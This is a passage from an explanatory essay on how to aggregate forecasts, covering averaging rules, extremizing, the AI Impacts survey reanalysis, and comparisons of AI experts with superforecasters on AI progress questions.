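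Sevilla's comparison has no margins of error, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. The geometric mean of odds may also have come first partly because Metaculus users were underconfident before 2020, meaning that their forecasts were too close to 50%. This method usually gives a result further from 50% than averaging probabilities does, so it would have corrected some of that error even if it were the wrong method in principle. A later comparison on the forum covered only the 330 most recent questions, when users were better calibrated. The geometric mean of odds still came first, but only narrowly, with a Brier score of 0.090, against 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean.

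Metaculus's Community Prediction for yes-or-no questions is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the 50th. The table suggests that this weighted median is slightly less accurate than a weighted geometric mean of odds. But one user cannot move the median far by entering an absurd number, which is useful on a website that anyone can join.

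Few tests of this kind cover AI. One survey asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025 and took the median of the forecasters' medians. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, that aggregate was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the aggregate underestimated the growth of AI revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public mind. A different average would probably not have fixed the revenue forecast, because most of the forecasters made the same error.

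### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

A timeline forecast can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. An analyst can average several forecasters' curves in two ways. Pooling probabilities means picking a year and averaging the forecasters' probabilities for that year. Averaging quantiles means picking a probability, such as 50%, and averaging the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it.

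The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one forecaster's distribution for the arrival of AGI is centered on 2030 and another's on 2060, both normal with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging quantiles produces a normal distribution centered on 2045, with the same standard deviation. It gives a 90% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2050, although each forecaster put that chance at about 0.04%. Pooling puts half of the probability around 2030 and half around 2060.

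Publishing only the median date hides this difference, because the pooled distribution and the quantile average both have a median of 2045. The middle 80% of the pooled distribution runs from about 2027 to 2063, compared with 2041 to 2049 for the quantile average.

The better method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If AGI arrives in 2030, the pooled forecast has a log score of −2.7 and the quantile average has −14.5. If it arrives in 2045, the pooled forecast scores −14.5 and the quantile average scores −2.0. Quantile averaging, which averages the forecasters' dates, therefore works well when people are estimating the same thing with errors in both directions, so that the truth tends to lie between their estimates. Pooling works better when they hold rival theories, one of which may be right.

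Averaging log odds, the rule that did best on yes-or-no questions, can also produce a timeline that no member of the group finds plausible. For whole distributions, the rule takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' densities and rescales it. In this example, that gives exactly the same single peak at 2045 as averaging quantiles.

In 2013 Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler compared averaging quantiles with pooling. They proved that both methods give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles never gives a wider distribution. Averaging quantiles was also more accurate on economists' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. However, economists forecasting next year's growth mostly share the same data and models, and their ranges overlap. People who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 often disagree about whether current methods can get there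 at all. Pooling suits that kind of disagreement better, although nobody can test this on AGI until it arrives. Metaculus also pools forecasts for date questions, using a weighted average of its users' distributions.

### How AI Impacts combines researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Its best-known result is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

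Each respondent gave only three points, such as the years by which the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, so the date depends on how the researchers built full curves from them. They fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero, to each person's points, then took the mean probability across the curves for each year.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rebuilt this calculation and tried other methods. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Even so, using curves that match all three points exactly hardly changed the combined result.

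The choice of average mattered more. Averaging years with an arithmetic mean did not work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was in 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and those values dominate the average.

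Adamczewski got the geometric mean of odds to work by raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. The result roughly matched the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean on these data is therefore a little like treating anyone who is more than 90% sure, either way, as only 90% sure. That is odd, because the survey asked people for the dates by which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

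Adamczewski chose the median instead, partly because it avoids the choice between averaging years and averaging probabilities. If half of the respondents' forecasts reach 30% by 2040, the median probability for 2040 is 30% and the median year for 30% is 2040. Adamczewski also merged two questions that AI Impacts had reported separately, one about when machines would be able to do every task and the other about when they would be able to do every occupation.

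| Calculation | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The reanalysis moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073, but little of that shift comes from switching from the mean to the median. Adamczewski notes that the two methods give very similar 50% dates when each question is analyzed separately. Most of the shift must therefore come from merging the answers about tasks with the much later answers about occupations.

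Using the median instead of the mean mainly changes the spread of the combined forecast. In every case Adamczewski examined, the median gave a narrower distribution, which makes the group look more certain. But the researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. If the upper cluster grew from 49% to 51% of respondents, the median could jump from near 0% to near 100%, while the mean would rise by only about two points. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, but very high confidence that a chart should show the range of answers. Readers who see both clusters can at least tell that a single curve between them represents few people's views.

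### Why the wording of a question moves the date

Grace and colleagues published a 50% date of 2116 for occupations, 69 years after their date for tasks. Adamczewski's rerun of the same method gives 2110 for occupations. The gap between tasks and occupations is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

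The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace people in particular jobs. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

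AI Impacts also varied the question format, giving half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asking for years, and giving the other half fixed years and asking for probabilities. With fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years. With fixed years, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Most respondents had probably never worked out a full timeline, so they may have built their answers around the numbers in the question.

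A different average cannot remove these effects, because they are already in the answers. Merging the versions, as Adamczewski did, at least stops an author from picking the date that suits an argument. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found six that gave only the earlier date, for tasks, one that gave both, and 13 that gave neither. The objection to merging is that the merged date, 2073, is not an answer to either question, just as 2045 did not match the view of either confident forecaster. Publishing both dates side by side would tell readers more, if people quoted both.

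Conditions in a question can also change the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's midpoint of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the published points. This estimate is rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

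Changes between survey rounds are more informative than any single date, as long as the wording and the calculation stay the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues' date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Both dates moved earlier after a year that included the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that researchers really changed their minds.

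Katja Grace wrote in July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. AI Impacts plans to analyze future rounds with Adamczewski's code, which offers a choice of averages and curves. A new headline date could therefore reflect a change in method rather than opinion, so readers should check whether the analysts recalculated the 2023 date in the same way.

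## When should an averaged forecast be made more extreme?

If five people each put the chance of an event at 70%, their mean, median, trimmed mean and geometric mean of odds are all 70%, but their combined evidence may justify a much higher forecast. Suppose all five began at 50% and then each learned something that raised their estimate to 70%. If they all read the same article, the group has only one piece of evidence and should forecast 70%. If each found independent evidence, the group should forecast 98.6%.

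Extremizing moves an average forecast further from the forecasters' starting point to account for evidence they do not all share. It has made forecasts of world events much more accurate. It is riskier on AI questions, where forecasters share much of their information and often cannot agree on a starting point.

### From evidence to a formula

By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so someone who started at even odds must have found evidence that multiplied them by 2.33. Five independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply even odds by 2.33⁵, or about 69, which gives a probability of 98.6%. The evidence is independent if, to someone who already knew whether the event would happen, one person's evidence would give no clue to another's.

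Log odds turn this multiplication into addition. A forecast of 70% has log odds of 0.85, and five of them add up to 4.24, which again is 98.6%. An analyst gets the same result by multiplying the mean log odds by five. The general formula is

log odds of the group = a × mean log odds of the members,

where a is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 gives the ordinary geometric mean of odds and suits a group whose members all have the same evidence. A factor equal to the number of members suits a group whose evidence is fully independent. Most groups are somewhere in between. A factor of 1.73, for which there is a theoretical argument in large groups, turns 0.85 into 1.47, or 81%.

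This version works only for a starting point of 50%, where the log odds are zero. If s is the log odds of some other starting point, the formula becomes

log odds of the group = s + a × (mean log odds of the members − s).

### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why averaged forecasts are too cautious. One is that near either end of the probability scale, errors have less room on the side closer to the end. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three people who make random errors say 81%, 95% and 98.8%. The low and high forecasts are equally far from 95% in log odds, but the low one is much further off in percentage points, so the mean is only 91.6%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 95%.

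People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes evidence that this tendency carries over to the combined forecast.

The other cause, shown in the five-person example, is that people who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to the starting point. Averaging their forecasts keeps all of that caution, although the group as a whole has seen more evidence than any one member. This affects the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds alike. Baron and colleagues point out that the median can therefore help separate the two causes, since any caution left in it should come from the second.

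A group's average can be too cautious even when its members are too confident. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues found that individuals were overconfident at every level of confidence. Events they called certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time. Yet the project's best algorithm made the combined forecast more extreme. Averaging had already canceled many individual mistakes, so the average warranted more confidence than the individual forecasts did.

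### How much extremizing has helped

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, assumed that each forecaster's log odds equal the correct log odds divided by a factor a, plus random noise. Under that assumption, the best estimate is the mean log odds multiplied by a, which is the formula above. On their 69 geopolitical questions, the plausible range for the best value of a was 1.16 to 3.92. If five forecasters all say 70%, factors in that range give a combined forecast between 73% and 97%.

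A later analysis with more data, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, used 462 Good Judgment Project questions with an average of about 500 forecasters each. The mean probability was on the correct side of 50% for about 91% of the questions, so moving it further from 50% usually helped. The best factor was about 3.4, and it improved the average Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. Powell and colleagues chose the factor on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that each tenth was tested once. The gain therefore isn't just a result of fitting the factor to known outcomes.

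Their factor is high partly because they applied it to the mean probability, which is affected by both of Baron's causes. The geometric mean of odds already corrects for the first cause, so it needs a smaller factor. An analyst who uses a published factor therefore also has to use the averaging rule it was applied to.

Extremizing also made the worst errors worse. Powell and colleagues found that the more accurate methods made larger mistakes when they failed, and that rounding every forecast to 0% or 100% was too extreme. The gain in accuracy is an average over hundreds of questions, most of which turned out as the crowd expected.

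Powell and colleagues improved accuracy further by accounting for minority opinions. If most people say 10% and a few say 80%, the forecasts have a long upper tail. The researchers' formula measures this asymmetry and moves the group's forecast toward the minority if past minorities were well informed, or away from it if they were not. In the Good Judgment Project, minorities were well informed, and the adjustment reduced the Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046. Extremizing alone takes account of such a minority only through its small effect on the average.

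### Why overlapping evidence matters

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses an example to show that no fixed factor is right for every group. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after watching the same flip, the group's answer should be 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the coin, it should be 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from one question which answer is right.

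Their general model treats the evidence about an event as a large pool of small pieces, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, which has a 50% chance before anyone looks. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The best combined forecast of N people then comes from averaging their forecasts on the probit scale, a relative of log odds that uses the normal distribution, and multiplying by

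g × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

With complete overlap, λ, g and the multiplier all equal 1. The table applies the formula to five people who each forecast 70% after seeing a tenth of the evidence.

| Evidence that any two members have in common | Multiplier | Group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.00 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 82% |
| 25% | 2.74 | 92% |

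Adding people justifies little further extremizing once their evidence overlaps. If any two members share half of their evidence, five people justify a forecast of 82%, and an unlimited number justify only about 87%. The average from a survey of 1,000 people who follow the same AI news therefore needs much less extremizing than one might expect from the survey's size.

An analyst can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts themselves. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the forecasters know a lot, and forecasts close together suggest that they know much the same things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried this on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered, using only forecasts from the first three days. The mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128, and the model's forecast 0.123.

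That 7% improvement over the mean is far smaller than the 38% that Powell and colleagues got from the much larger crowd. The comparison is rough, because Powell and colleagues learned their factor from past outcomes and the superforecaster analysis did not. But the smaller gain fits what Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report from the project's other studies, where the average of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing. Team members had already exchanged articles and arguments, so each forecast included much of what the others knew, and extremizing their average would count that evidence again.

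In the model, expertise can raise or lower the multiplier. Knowing more raises it if the overlap in forecasters' knowledge stays the same, but experts also tend to know the same things, which lowers it. In the Good Judgment Project, averaged forecasts needed less extremizing when the forecasters rated their own expertise higher, so the overlap seems to have mattered more.

### When to move the average the other way

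Sometimes an average is already too extreme and should be made less so. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) call this adjustment anti-extremizing and use an example with only a few loans to show why it can be right.

Two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50%. After seeing d defaults in n loans, an expert should estimate (1 + d)/(2 + n). The first expert sees two loans that both defaulted and estimates 75%. The second sees one default in two loans and estimates 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

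If the experts saw four different loans, three of which defaulted, the correct forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%, and the analyst should extremize the average. If the same default was in both samples, there were only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the correct forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average counts the shared default twice, so the analyst should move the average toward 50%.

The overlap doesn't always reverse the adjustment. If the second expert had also seen two defaults, including the common one, the average would be 75% and the correct forecast 80%. Lichtendahl and colleagues conclude that overlap calls for weaker extremizing and more frequent anti-extremizing, and that the right direction depends on the particular forecasts.

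Their method did better than existing ones at forecasting mortgage defaults and defective used cars. The forecasts came from three machine-learning algorithms, with tens of thousands of past outcomes or more to learn from. Human panels on AI have far fewer past outcomes, so the result supports the theory more than it shows such panels how to combine their forecasts.

### Choosing the starting point

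Many extremizing formulas push every forecast away from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues object that this makes little sense for rare events. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. They define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate, the probability before anyone has specific evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, apply the same principle to forecasts of quantities, moving the average forecast away from the quantity's long-run mean.

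The choice of starting probability can reverse what a low forecast implies. Suppose five people each put the chance of some AI disaster at 3%. If they all started at 1%, each has found evidence that roughly triples the odds. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 269 and imply a probability of about 73%. If they all started at 10%, each has found independent evidence against the disaster, and the group should be almost sure that it won't happen.

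| Starting point | Identical evidence (a = 1) | a = 1.73 | Independent evidence (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6.5% | 73% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.24% | 0.000003% |

An analyst who extremizes with a factor of 1.73 reports 0.24% when moving the forecast away from 50%, but 6.5% when moving it away from 1%. This 27-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of starting point, which the published result may never mention. The 73% figure is no more reliable, because it assumes that five people found alarming evidence with no common source.

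Weather records give forecasters a starting point for rain in Phoenix, but nobody has a record of how often technologies like advanced AI cause catastrophes. Some forecasters start near zero because no such catastrophe has happened, while others start from general arguments about creating machines more capable than people. If the team members started from different probabilities, there is no single starting point s to put into the formula.

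### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a rule that works tolerably well however the evidence overlaps. They imagine that an analyst chooses the rule first and an adversary then chooses the pattern of evidence that makes it perform worst. The analyst's score is the reduction in squared error, compared with reporting the starting point, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve.

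With five experts, picking one at random guarantees at least 20% of the possible improvement. Averaging their forecasts guarantees 33.6%, and no rule that doesn't use the starting point can guarantee more than 36%. If the analyst knows the starting point and moves the average further from it, the guarantee rises to 41.2%.

The factor that achieves this depends on the size of the group. It is 1.29 for two people, 1.53 for five and 1.71 for fifty, and it approaches the square root of 3, or 1.73, as the group grows. The paper's opening example is a forecast of economic growth, where the historical average is 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean prediction is 1.3%. Multiplying its distance from the historical average by 1.42, the factor for three forecasts, gives a forecast of 0.6%. If the rule is applied to log odds and five people who start from 50% all say 70%, the combined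 forecast is 79%, compared with 81% using the large-group factor.

The guarantee assumes projective substitutes, which means roughly that each additional expert's evidence adds less the more evidence the group already has. More exactly, if two groups of experts both learn one more expert's evidence, the first group must not become worse at predicting the second group's forecast.

This assumption can fail when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Suppose two people each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and an event happens if the digits differ. Each person must forecast 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two forecasts, though the two people would know it if they shared their digits. Something similar could happen on an AI question if one specialist knows that a new training method works only with enormous computing power, and another knows that a company has just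 bought that much. Neither fact alone would change a forecast by much, and the specialists would have to talk to each other to combine them.

The guarantee is also weak for large groups, because it shrinks in proportion to the number of experts. For a hundred people, it is about 2.6% of the possible improvement. Most real groups should do far better than the worst case, and a factor that protects against the worst case isn't necessarily the best one for them. Neyman has cautioned that the theory concerns estimates of quantities, so applying it to log odds is an extra step, and recommends taking the factor from past data when possible.

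Jaime Sevilla did this with the 899 resolved Metaculus questions from the earlier comparison of averaging rules. The table shows the results when recent forecasts get more weight.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Factor of 1.55, chosen to fit these questions | 0.111 | −0.350 |
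| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

When averaged forecasts were moved away from 50%, a factor derived from theory did as well as one chosen using the known outcomes. Moving them away from 36% instead, the share of these questions that resolved Yes, doubled the gain in the Brier score. This change reverses some adjustments, so that an average of 45% rises to 52% instead of falling to 41%. But Sevilla knew the 36% only because the questions had already resolved, so the last row overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

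Part of the gain probably comes from Metaculus users having been underconfident before 2020. A critic in the same online discussion put their underconfidence at about 22% then and about 4% more recently. The critic added that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one is no reason to expect the same underconfidence in future. Metaculus forecasts are also less independent than answers to a private poll, because users can often see the Community Prediction.

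### What a shared error costs

Extremizing assumes that people who agree have found separate reasons for the same conclusion. If they agree because they share a mistake, extremizing magnifies it. In a set of 500 general-knowledge statements used by Powell and colleagues, half were true, but the average respondent leaned toward "true" on about 75%. The question-writers had often made the false statements by altering a few words of a true fact, and Powell and colleagues suspect that these statements still sounded authoritative. Simply moving the averages further from 50% would have made the errors larger. The formula Powell and colleagues used avoided some of this damage because it could also lower every forecast, but that adjustment was fitted to statements whose answers were already known.

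Making the average more extreme would have worsened one AI forecast in the XPT. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it happened. Multiplying the log odds of that forecast by 1.73 gives 0.15%, which would have worsened the log score from −3.8 to −6.5 but the Brier score only from 0.955 to 0.997.

If the event had not happened, the extremized forecast would have improved the log score by only 0.02. One such surprise therefore cancels the gains from about 125 similar forecasts in which the event does not happen. The extremized forecast has the better expected log score only if the true chance is below about 0.8%, and the superforecasters' own estimate was almost three times that.

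A different starting point would not have fixed the forecast. Moving 2.3% away from 1% with the same factor gives 4.2%, which is still far too low. The superforecasters had collectively underestimated progress in mathematics, and no adjustment based only on their forecasts could have revealed this.

### Which AI questions are suitable

The best candidates for making an averaged forecast more extreme are near-term questions from a long series of similar ones, answered by people who had not seen one another's forecasts. An analyst can then use earlier questions to choose the factor that sets how far to move the average, and test it on later ones. The starting point can be the share of earlier questions that resolved Yes, or quick estimates that well-calibrated generalists make before doing any research. In the second case, the analyst treats the experts' forecasts as evidence that moves the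 group away from the generalists' estimates.

Even this record can mislead, because AI benchmark results tend to move together. A factor that looks reliable on a hundred questions may reflect only one or two surprises. If forecasters mostly underestimated progress in the year the questions covered, extremizing their low probabilities would have made the forecasts less accurate, but the same adjustment could help if progress later slowed. The analyst should therefore test the factor on questions from different years and publish the unadjusted average next to the adjusted one.

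Panels that have discussed a question at length need little or no adjustment, for the same reason as the superforecaster teams. The same is true of surveys of specialists who read the same papers. Extremizing is easier to justify when the forecasters work from different material, for instance when one follows chip production, another designs benchmarks and a third studies how companies adopt AI. Even then, a modest factor is safer than one calculated as if their evidence were fully independent.

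Forecasts of AGI and of AI catastrophe meet almost none of these conditions. No series of resolved questions shows whether the average is too cautious, and forecasters disagree about the starting point. The usual formula would also make every small risk look smaller. The median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid, and moving that forecast away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 would turn it into 0.035%. The new number would look more precise and more reassuring, although nobody had learned anything new about the risk. For these questions the factor should stay at 1.

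## Who has forecast AI progress better, AI experts or superforecasters?

AI experts have forecast AI progress somewhat better than superforecasters, mainly because both groups underestimated it and the superforecasters did so more. The evidence comes from a few questions with correlated answers, during years when anyone who habitually expected fast progress would have done well. By 2026 the superforecasters had raised their forecasts to nearly match the experts'.

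### The claim about intelligence analysts

The belief that generalists beat specialists owes a lot to one statistic, that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Mellers and other members of the Good Judgment Project gave this figure in a 2017 article, citing a study by Goldstein and three colleagues that used 139 geopolitical questions to compare the project's forecasts with an internal prediction market for analysts.

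The study did not test superforecasters on their own. The project's most accurate entry was an algorithm that combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the intelligence community's forecasts. When the volunteers traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. Most of the 30% advantage therefore seems to come from the algorithm, which the analysts' market did not have.

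Leech and Yagudin (2022) checked the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* but at first repeated part of the mistake. They corrected their review after readers objected and a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Some indirect evidence favors the superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, a market open only to them was about as accurate as the algorithm, which had beaten the analysts a year earlier. But this inference combines results from two different years.

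A clear win over the analysts would not have settled how generalists compare with domain experts. Analysts specialize, but the tournament's questions ranged across the world, so an analyst who studies the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the ruble. The analysts in the market were also volunteers, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that they were a small part of the profession and may have been unusually good at forecasting.

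Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared generalists with real domain experts. In the best one, skilled forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin were 99% sure that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% sure that they beat simple models, but saw no good case that they beat experts. They suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in machine learning, because predicting what a larger model will do requires some understanding of how performance grows with size.

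### Early forecasts of AI benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasters from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests, to estimate the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks each year until 2025. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best score so far was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and was surprised by their forecasts.

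The record reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast that had surprised Steinhardt. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, where the best score was 67.5% instead of the expected 57.1%. They were much closer on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress in recognizing actions in videos and overestimating it in classifying images altered to fool the system.

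For the next round, in 2023, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters from best to worst: the Metaculus community, Steinhardt (just behind), the XPT's domain experts, the Hypermind forecasters, and the XPT's superforecasters. The experts' central estimates were close to the Hypermind forecasters', but the experts gave wider ranges and so were less overconfident. Knowing the field seems to have helped them judge how uncertain to be, although a handful of benchmarks is weak evidence.

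The journalist Kelsey Piper helped draft a post arguing that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters. Earlier forecasts were not always too cautious, however. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed their estimates after ChatGPT's release, judged them about right overall.

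An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, studied a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that paid cash prizes. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Expecting everything related to AI to grow quickly would have made forecasts better on some of these questions and worse on others.

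### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

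The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

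The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

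The two groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
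| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' 2022 forecasts were better than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but they were still poor. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

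On climate technology, domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on AI, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

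Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The medians seem to have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. An organizer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from adding a trend line and more forecasters than from choosing between experts and superforecasters.

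### A discussion that made the experts less accurate

Participants in the XPT forecast the cost of computing power for the most expensive AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The experts' initial estimates were much higher than the superforecasters'. By the end of the discussions, the experts had lowered their estimates a lot, while the superforecasters had raised theirs only a little.

Participants who argued for low figures expected less than $40 million in 2024, less than $110 million in 2030 and no more than $200 million in 2050. They said training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and companies were cutting spending. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of the models, and a shortage of text to keep language models small.

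In April 2023, six months after the tournament closed, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That figure may include more than the computing power for a single training run, but spending has since risen far beyond it. The experts' first estimates were probably too low as well, and the discussion made them less accurate.

One forum commenter suspected groupthink, having seen superforecasters defer to one another elsewhere. The experts may also have deferred to people with better forecasting records. Even without social pressure, a careful expert could have been persuaded, because each argument for a low figure was reasonable in 2022. The Good Judgment Project's teams improved partly because they soon learned which members' arguments had held up, but nobody in the XPT could check an argument about 2024 until the tournament was over. Only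 the record of the experts' initial forecasts shows that they started closer to the truth.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts, so they were not selected as established experts or proven forecasters. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

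| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
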